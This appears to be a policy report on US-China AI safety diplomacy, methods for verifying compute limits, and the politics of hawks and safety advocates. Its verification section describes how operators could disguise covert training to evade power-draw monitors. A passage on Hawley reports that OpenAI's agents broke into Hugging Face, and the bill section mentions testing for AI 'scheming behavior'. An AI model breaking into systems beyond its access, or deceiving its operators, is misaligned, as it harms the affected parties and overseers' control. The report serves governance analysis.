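In a letter on 23 September, the day before the Washington summit, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced models. They also wanted human control over autonomous weapons and asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported. They compared the task to nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union. They did not want American safety rules to wait for an agreement with Beijing.

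The senators addressed the problem of cheating by asking for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They did not offer China any chips. Elizabeth Warren signed the letter and, the same day, appeared with Chuck Schumer at a news conference on Trump's meeting with Xi. Schumer was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. A politician can want both chip controls and a treaty, though no Republican signed the letter.

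Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council that day that governments move more gradually. They could begin with something every country would accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check one another's promises, and later a global system of alerts. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the September dialogue should define the most urgent dangers and look at ways to slow development together.

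Most of these proposals are more modest than the agreement hawks usually attack. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University explained that bigger steps are unlikely soon because both governments, though they want to avoid a catastrophe, also value AI as a way to compete with each other.

### Which agreements the objections rule out

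The claim that talks weaken America's resolve is the only objection that would count against every agreement, because it condemns the talking itself. It also has the least evidence behind it. How much the others matter depends on what the United States would lose if China broke its word:

| Agreement | What the United States would lose if China cheated | Objections that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Very little, unless officials came to rely on Chinese warnings | China may fail to use it |
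| Exchange of testing methods | Some technical knowledge | China may want the technology more than the safety |
| Human control over military action | Some speed in a war | Cheating would be hard to see |
| Speed limit or pause | Much or all of its lead | China may cheat, and nobody may notice in time |
| Chips for safety | Chips that it could not get back | All of these, and the lead would shrink even if China kept its word |

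Hawks are right about the last row, and Singer and Sheehan agree with them. Their objections to a speed limit are strong for now, because the US lead is short and the two governments have no tested way to check each other's training runs. Better verification or a longer lead would weaken those objections.

Few of the hawks' arguments against an AI agreement apply to a hotline for AI incidents, though it could still fail. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. An unanswered call about a runaway AI system would be much more serious, but the United States would be no worse off than without a hotline.

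American officials could also use the channel to test, with little risk, whether Beijing keeps its word. The two governments could agree on a list of incidents that each must report, and American officials could compare China's reports with information from intelligence and outside researchers. If China failed to report an accident the Americans already knew about, hawks would have new evidence to support their distrust. Trump and Xi could settle the list when they meet in Miami in mid-December.

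## How limits on AI could be verified between rivals

Chris McGuire's claim that an AI agreement with China would be "impossible to verify" is true of only some agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that governments could probably check many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they had the political will and let foreign inspectors in. It also found that most of the methods it reviewed would need years of development.

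A verifier would have to know where the AI chips are and what they are being used for, because the same chip can run a chatbot or help train the next one. If the agreement also limits research, the verifier would have to find out whether anyone is doing banned work, some of which needs very few chips.

### The MIRI draft

MIRI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, published the most detailed proposal in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with commentary, but admitted that no government was ready to sign it. The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council that acts by consensus.

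The draft limits training by the number of operations used:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first show its code and data to the treaty's technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Training below 10²² FLOP needs no permission.

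These limits are very low. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above the main threshold, though people could keep using them. President Biden's order required only reports, and only above 10²⁶ FLOP. Even supporters of a ban disagree about its level by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared four proposals and found thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

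The draft also covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to move such clusters into declared sites and submit a register of every chip's type and location. It would have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

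Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train would be restricted, and some of it banned. Work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to spread training across many sites would also be restricted. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

A country that broke the rules could face closer monitoring or sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage, seize or bomb its AI hardware, and the draft calls on everyone not to treat a proportionate attack as a provocation. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

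The council's consensus rule is a serious weakness in MIRI's draft, because China or the United States could block a finding against itself. Either could also veto a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. The draft partly makes up for these vetoes by leaving both countries free to spy on each other and act on what they find. But bombing a Chinese data centre would mean attacking a nuclear power, so the realistic penalty for Chinese cheating is that the United States stops complying too.

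### From operations to chips

A short calculation shows how many chips a cheat would need. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. In a day it performs

86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations,

so 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would need 29 days, and 16 chips about five years. Scher and colleagues put the time for 16 chips at only two years, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of top speed.

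The table uses the slower speed. Its third column assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, the historical trend the draft cites. The last column follows the draft's assessment of how easily governments could find a site.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to the same ability after three years | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 15 minutes | Easy |
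| 10,000 | 3 days | 2.6 hours | Fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 day | Uncertain |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 11 days | Hard |
| 16 | 5 years | 67 days | Very hard |

Verification would naturally focus on large clusters because they are the fastest way to break the limit and the easiest to find. But after three years of better methods, 16 chips could do in about two months what takes them five years today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. MIRI wants to restrict research because such advances let small clusters do more.

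A cheat could also spread the work across many small sites. Suppose someone hides 16 chips at each of 100 sites and links them over the internet. Even if the slow connections halve the chips' effective speed, the 1,600 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 36 days. The draft forbids this by counting chips that work together as one cluster, however far apart they are, but inspectors would still have to find 100 sites that each hold two or three servers.

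### Finding the chips

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about ten megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A thousand chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts and missed all four below that, though the sample was tiny. The Federation of American Scientists treats satellite imagery as one method among several.

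Electricity records are of limited use for finding data centres. A steady load of ten megawatts stands out, but it could belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to places such as aluminium smelters to make sure that nobody has turned them into data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite sales records that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Hiding 100,000 chips in one place would be difficult, but they could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Even a site with 10,000 chips could break MIRI's limit in three days. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

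China's chip register would be especially hard to check. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a buyer John Moolenaar has pursued, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. An honest register would have to include chips that American law forbade China to buy, so Washington would probably have to offer an amnesty. The Chip Security Act, which hawks want for other reasons, could help by tracking American chips abroad.

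New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most AI processors, three firms make nearly all the fast memory they use, and ASML supplies machines needed to produce them. Huawei's chips, however, come from a separate Chinese supply chain. If a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output went missing, based on David Feith's highest estimate, those chips would have the combined computing power of 16,000 Nvidia B300s, which are much more powerful than H100s. An agreement would therefore need inspectors inside Chinese chip factories.

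### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors have found a chip, they may be able to tell what it is doing from the electricity it draws. During training, the chip processes some data, calculates how the model's weights should change, and then updates them. The update, which shows up as a brief dip in current, never happens when a model is only answering questions.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it while the chip trained and ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary AI use and everything else with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. They then tried to disguise training in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it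 had no examples of that disguise. The fourth mixed small training updates into ordinary use, and the software caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looks for a dip in the probe's signal raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested software that was trained only on permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid within permitted work on one chip, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a real system would have to combine signals or tolerate more missed violations.

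Kimpson also found that an operator could defeat his method by secretly running training while the inspectors recorded the permitted work, because the software could learn to treat that training as permitted. In one case, adding a minute and a half of training to 28 minutes of recordings cut the detection of one kind of hidden training to zero without triggering an alarm. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control the recording themselves.

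Putting one power meter on the whole building would be cheaper. Thousands of chips training together work hard and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a simulation in which this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step and prevented detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87% of those runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

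A power meter is worse at showing how much computing took place, because an operator can vary how much energy each operation uses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone set only a loose upper limit on how much computing an operator could hide. The limit became much tighter if inspectors could also rerun the declared work and compare.

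These results are better than a sceptic like McGuire would expect, but they come from single chips and a simulation. None of the studies tested a working data centre whose owner could use a government's resources to cheat.

Even with a better meter, the draft's checks could miss banned research done by AI agents. A data centre that trains nothing could now run thousands of these agents, and measurements of its current would correctly show that its chips were only answering requests. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers thought AI models were not yet capable enough for their ordinary use to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. By September 2026, Dario Amodei was warning that AI was helping to build its successors.

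### Methods that exist and methods that do not

Inspectors could start counting chips, installing cameras and sealing equipment as soon as governments let them in. Limits on the connections between chips are also close to ready, because training moves far more data than answering questions does. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that copying a model with 70 billion parameters over a link of five kilobits a second would take more than three years.

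Monitoring built into the chips would need fewer visits, and it could cover military data centres that governments would never open to foreigners. The time a chip takes to answer servers in known places could show roughly where it is. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers, and today's chips are probably not secure enough to resist a government. Scher and colleagues expect good versions of this monitoring to take two to five years, though engineers might fit simpler devices to existing chips sooner.

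Rerunning a developer's declared work would be a powerful check, because a false declaration would give a different result. This would require a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, and nobody has built one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, includes such a centre and special monitoring hardware in one of its schemes. The report concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Rules for AI inside weapons and other mobile devices would be much harder to check, which is a problem for any pledge to keep humans in control of such weapons.

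Human sources are available now. The draft would protect people who report violations and offer them and their families asylum. American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers and monitor where they work. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews, however, and a Chinese engineer is unlikely to reveal a secret project in front of a Chinese official. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor, but tens of millions of people may know the basics. A large secret project would probably leak, but one run by three people with a new idea and ordinary computers might not.

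### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Governments already accept for nuclear material much of what MIRI proposes for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Like enriched uranium, chips are expensive to make, can be made in only a few places, and have peaceful uses.

Most IAEA inspections, though, are meant to stop countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The treaties that let Washington and Moscow inspect each other are a closer model for two rivals that already have the technology. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side could watch the gates of a former missile factory for 13 years and weigh the vehicles that left. Those inspectors could see whether a missile had left the factory, but inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is being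 used to break the rules.

The comparison between AI and nuclear material is weakest on quantities. The IAEA has long treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb, but the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year as methods improve. Uranium also leaves radioactive traces that inspectors can find on a swab. And uranium can't be copied, whereas someone who trains or steals a forbidden model can copy it to any computer powerful enough to run it.

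Rivals can also make agreement possible by limiting only what they can check. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where tests were hard to detect.

### Which agreements could be checked now

How much cheating an agreement can survive depends mostly on its compute threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes a hundred times as many chip-days as reaching 10²⁴. The table's figures are for a country hiding 10,000 H100s, the low end of the range Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out.

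| Agreement | Could governments check it now? | What 10,000 hidden chips could do |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres and count their chips | Yes, if they admit inspectors | Make the count wrong |
| No training above 10²⁷ FLOP | Largely, with inspectors at every large site | Break the limit in eight years |
| No training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Largely, in the same way | Break it in nine and a half months |
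| No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Only at declared sites | Break it in three days |
| No research towards superintelligence | No | Run AI agents that do the research |

A declaration could still be useful despite a good deal of cheating, because neither country would slow down in return for it. Intelligence agencies could also compare it with their own findings. The limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is less secure than the figure of eight years of training suggests. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a country that cheats could wait two years, train for less than one, and have an equally capable model in about three. That would still give the other side time to notice. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could still work if a country hid a few thousand chips, but probably not if it hid a site with 10,000, unless inspectors found the site within months.

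Inspectors could only partly verify the kind of speed limit Amodei wants. They could enforce a cap on each country's yearly training compute, but they couldn't easily tell whether its laboratories were using that compute more efficiently.

McGuire is right about the agreement MIRI most wants. Just 1,000 hidden chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within about a month, and one small team could defeat a research ban. MIRI sets its limit that low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. Raising the limit to 10²⁷ would make it much easier to verify, but would permit models trained with a thousand times as much compute as MIRI thinks prudent.

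## Whether the alliance is tactical or principled

Until governments can verify limits on AI in China, nearly any strict safety measure will make the United States lose some of its lead. How hawks respond to that loss is the best evidence of whether their alliance with AI safety advocates is tactical or principled.

In a tactical alliance, groups with different final aims cooperate on particular measures. Such an alliance between China hawks and AI safety advocates should hold when a measure serves both aims and break when a measure would reduce the US lead over China in AI. In a principled alliance, each group accepts part of the other's aim as its own, so the alliance should survive some sacrifices. For example, a hawk would give up weeks or months of the lead to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

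Four years of agreement on chip controls can't show whether the alliance is tactical or principled, because hawks would probably support the controls either way. If a hawk has a 90% chance of backing them in both cases, his support is not evidence for either. But suppose he has a 60% chance of backing a costly safety test if the alliance is principled and a 10% chance if it is tactical. His support for the test would then multiply the odds that the alliance is principled by six. That inference fails if he backs the test for some other reason, such as dislike of technology companies.

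### Export controls as a safety measure

Some of the people behind the 2022 chip controls feared both AI and China. Transformer cites a Wired report that traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at a Washington research centre and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Many in the Biden administration came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, which is a reason to fear both the technology and China.

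Other supporters call export controls a safety measure because they limit how many developers obtain powerful AI. In a post called "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", Zilan Qian argues that Americans who use the term this way alienate Chinese researchers and make it harder to work with them on other dangers.

Silicon Ranch replied that the controls do reduce the danger, even though nobody should expect Chinese researchers to welcome them. Different institutions can also handle controls and talks, with the US government and RAND working on chip restrictions while METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, talk to Chinese developers. Silicon Ranch ranked controls combined with talks first, controls alone second and talks alone last. The post compared this to nuclear policy, in which governments try to stop the spread of weapons but cooperate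 on reactor safety and waste.

The comparison with nuclear nonproliferation leaves out consent, since most countries promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, but China never agreed to go without advanced chips. Dividing the work between institutions also fails when one person proposes both chip controls and a slowdown, as Dario Amodei found when Beijing rejected his proposed slowdown. So safety advocates who ally with China hawks on chip controls may already be making an agreement with China less likely. Many would consider the alliance worthwhile anyway, because they doubt that China would agree to much.

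### Josh Hawley

Senator Hawley has proposed some of the toughest measures on both China and AI safety. His January 2025 decoupling bill would have banned trade in AI technology with China in either direction, joint research with Chinese companies, and American investment in Chinese AI. He warned that "every dollar and gig of data that flows into Chinese AI" would ultimately be used against the United States, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill would damage America's technical dominance. If they were right, Hawley was willing to risk some of America's lead to cut China off, but that doesn't show he would risk it for safety.

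The bill he introduced with Richard Blumenthal that September is a better test. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers to take part in the Energy Department's tests before releasing a large model. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. It would test for loss of control, for "scheming behavior", meaning attempts by an AI system to deceive its operators, and for ways a foreign adversary could weaponise the model. It would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

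The bill strictly requires developers to take part in testing but doesn't require their models to pass, so a developer who cooperated could release a model that had done badly. Developers could also train models and use them internally without waiting for the department, because the ban covers only release to outsiders. The minimum fine is $1 million a day, while OpenAI took in about $74 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. The bill would probably reduce the American lead only slightly, although it sets no deadline for the tests and a slow department could delay a release for months.

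Hawley proposed the AI evaluation bill while the White House was warning that regulation could hurt competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). A purely tactical ally would have had little reason to do so. But his reasons went beyond catastrophe. The bill also counts serious harm to jobs and civil liberties as an AI incident, and he complained that the risks of Big Tech's products "continue to grow unchecked and underreported", according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025).

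In November 2026 Hawley went much further and called for a moratorium on data centres. A national halt to construction would directly limit the computing power that the American lead depends on. His call came just after heavy Republican losses in the midterms, and he had earlier introduced a data centre bill about electricity prices. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) also reports that he had opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and had asked experts "who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

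Hawley therefore accepts a smaller US lead over China, and safety seems to be one of his reasons. But distrust of large technology companies explains more of his record than fear of losing control of AI. His record is also weak evidence of what other hawks think, since he and Blumenthal were the testing bill's only sponsors when they introduced it. Matt Hasan, an economist who discussed possible support for the moratorium with Newsweek, distinguished "a coalition demanding accountability" from one prepared to stop construction nationwide.

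### Steve Bannon

Bannon signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which has no exception for a country racing China. In September 2026, at a Washington conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, he said the United States should first "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party and then turn to regulation at home. Bernie Sanders, who had just left the stage, wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Curi (2026) concluded in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that speakers agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what they should be.

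No government can stop all smuggling and copying, so domestic rules that have to wait for a complete quarantine may never come. Putting the quarantine first, as Bannon proposes, also makes a ban on superintelligence harder to achieve, because a ban that preserved the American lead would need China's cooperation. Unlike Bannon's quarantine, Sanders's treaty would be an attempt to get that cooperation.

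Chips were still Bannon's priority on 2 December, when he cut away from a Trump event on his show to attack Nvidia. He called chips "the central issue of our national security" and Jensen Huang an "arms dealer", according to *Steve Bannon Angrily Dumps Out of Trump's White House Tour* (Austin, 2026). He also called chips a second kind of nuclear weapon. He used that comparison to argue for an embargo, though it could also support arms control.

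Bannon's opposition to preemption in 2025 shows that arguments about China do not always sway him, but the state laws he was defending placed very little burden on AI developers. Like Hawley, he often attacks the power of the technology industry, telling the conference that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". Hausenloy put him in the populist right, a faction separate from both the hawks and the accelerationists. By his own account, the part of the programme that would sacrifice the US lead over China comes second, which makes him closer to a tactical ally than Hawley is.

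### Anthropic

Anthropic argues that an American lead in AI makes safety work possible. Its paper *2028* (May 2026) proposed tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which it said could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warned that in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models without proper tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expected safety talks with China to go best when the United States was far ahead. As evidence that Chinese developers take less care, the paper noted that only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

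A month later, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of rules it wanted governments to impose on American developers, including itself. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research. Developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would publish a review of each company's own assessment. The framework also includes options for letting a government block a dangerous model, with court approval as one possible safeguard.

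Some of these rules would serve hawks directly by requiring developers to protect their weights from foreign thieves, test their own defences and report attempts at distillation. The others would at most delay releases, since none of them limits training. Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown could reduce the American lead over China much more, but he made it depend on other companies joining and on chip controls holding China back. Anthropic therefore accepts a large risk to the lead only if something else protects it first.

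This position could be sincere, or it could be a way to avoid ever slowing down. A firmer commitment would include how long a lead American developers need before they slow down, and by how much they would slow. Anthropic's commercial interest in chip controls also makes its motives harder to judge. The best evidence of its sincerity is its dispute with the Pentagon, in which it risked government business to keep its limits on military use.

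*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses the company of religious certainty and "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". The charge is harsh but has some basis, because Anthropic credits the chip controls when Chinese models fall behind and blames loopholes when they catch up. Both explanations may be correct, but together they mean that no change in the gap between US and Chinese models would count against the policy.

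### The proposed deal on preemption

Safety advocates had possible partners other than hawks. Late in 2025, while House leaders were trying to put preemption into the defence bill, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that safety advocates should strike a deal with the tech right. The advocates would accept limits on state AI laws in exchange for a federal law on frontier safety.

Each side had something the other needed. The tech right had already failed once to pass preemption and needed to win over some opponents. Safety advocates wanted a national rule that a federal agency could enforce. Many of the advocates' allies against preemption cared mainly about children, jobs or states' rights and might not support them on superintelligence.

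The risks fell more heavily on the safety side. A later Congress could weaken the federal rule while leaving the preemption in place. Safety advocates would also have angered Hawley, Bannon and the governors who had just helped them win.

No such deal was in place when House leaders dropped preemption from the bill in December. Trump's executive order then gave the tech right a federal campaign against state laws with no safety rule in return. The idea of a deal came back in 2026 in the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would both limit state laws in exchange for federal duties. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House, 2026) would also address hawks' concerns by counting theft of a model's weights, as well as loss of control of a model, as a critical safety incident.

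By then the largest developers had less reason to make concessions for a deal. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois safety bill. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that if enough big states passed similar laws, they would "de facto create a national standard". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that states had passed only modest measures close to what the industry was already doing, and suggested that these could be a model for a federal law.

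Safety advocates were asking for more than those laws require. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* includes mandatory standards, not written by developers alone, in its minimum terms for any federal law. In August, ARI (2026) proposed that the government hold every large developer's safety plan to minimum federal standards. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as the toughest measures in the company's own framework, and in June it told Congress not to block state laws without a federal law in place, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal standards* (2026).

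Leicht's proposal shows that the alliance could be tactical for safety advocates too. An advocate who accepted it would have sided with David Sacks against Hawley and Bannon on state laws, but could still have worked with Tom Cotton against Sacks on chips.

### A different dividing line

On another account, the deeper division is between hawks and safety advocates on one side and chip sellers and opponents of regulation on the other. The row over Nvidia in late 2026 makes this look plausible. Talking Points Memo reported on 24 November that Republicans were signalling support for tighter chip controls, possibly enough for a veto-proof majority. Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee, predicted that Elizabeth Warren and Republican colleagues would "put the screws to these people". PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026) reports that Jim Banks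 accused Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of dismissing warnings about national security.

The administration was also divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's best chips from China, according to PBS News' *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026). Sacks fits this account well, since he has defended chip sales and opposed most AI rules. Banks has written of a "dual mandate" to win the race with China while dealing with the security problems AI creates.

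If the account were right, people's views on chip controls would predict their views on safety rules at home. Several prominent figures do not fit:

| | Wants tight chip controls | Rejects tight chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Wants or accepts stronger safety rules at home | Hawley, Anthropic | Graylin and Rosenwasser |
| Wants light rules at home | David Feith | Sacks |

Feith, the most important exception, sides with safety advocates on every chip bill and with the tech right on domestic rules. Cotton, Banks and John Moolenaar have said much less about domestic rules than about chips, so their place in the table is uncertain. The rival account describes the fight over Nvidia well, but it does not predict who will vote for mandatory tests.

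Hausenloy described a policy that could unite hawks and safety advocates. He wrote that the most extreme of the hawks who want to obstruct China would have the United States restrain its own work on superintelligence in exchange for an agreement it could verify. On this view, a Chinese superintelligence would be so dangerous that preventing it is worth giving up an American one. A hawk could reach this position without caring about safety for its own sake, and a safety advocate would have no reason to object. The policy depends on inspections that neither government has yet agreed to, and none of the hawks' three chip bills offers China such an exchange.

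### What the polls ask

Opinion polls suggest that voters would let politicians accept a smaller American lead in AI for the sake of safety, but pollsters rarely ask them to choose between safety and beating China. Gallup came close in a survey of 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. Its partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt that focuses on America's technological rivalry with China. Respondents could choose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent, including 79% of Republicans, chose the rules, and 9% chose speed.

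The question did not mention China or say how long the delay would be. It also combined AI safety with data security, which people may value for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Someone who chose the rules might change their mind if told that the rules would let China take the lead. A University of Pennsylvania poll that Axios cited in May 2026 found that only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, but that figure does not measure willingness to fall behind.

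These results help explain why Hawley could call for a data centre moratorium after an election defeat. They are weak evidence of what Moolenaar or Cotton think, since both follow China far more closely than most voters and may weigh the lead differently. Pollsters could test the alliance by asking people who see China as the main threat how many months of the lead they would give up for a safety test.
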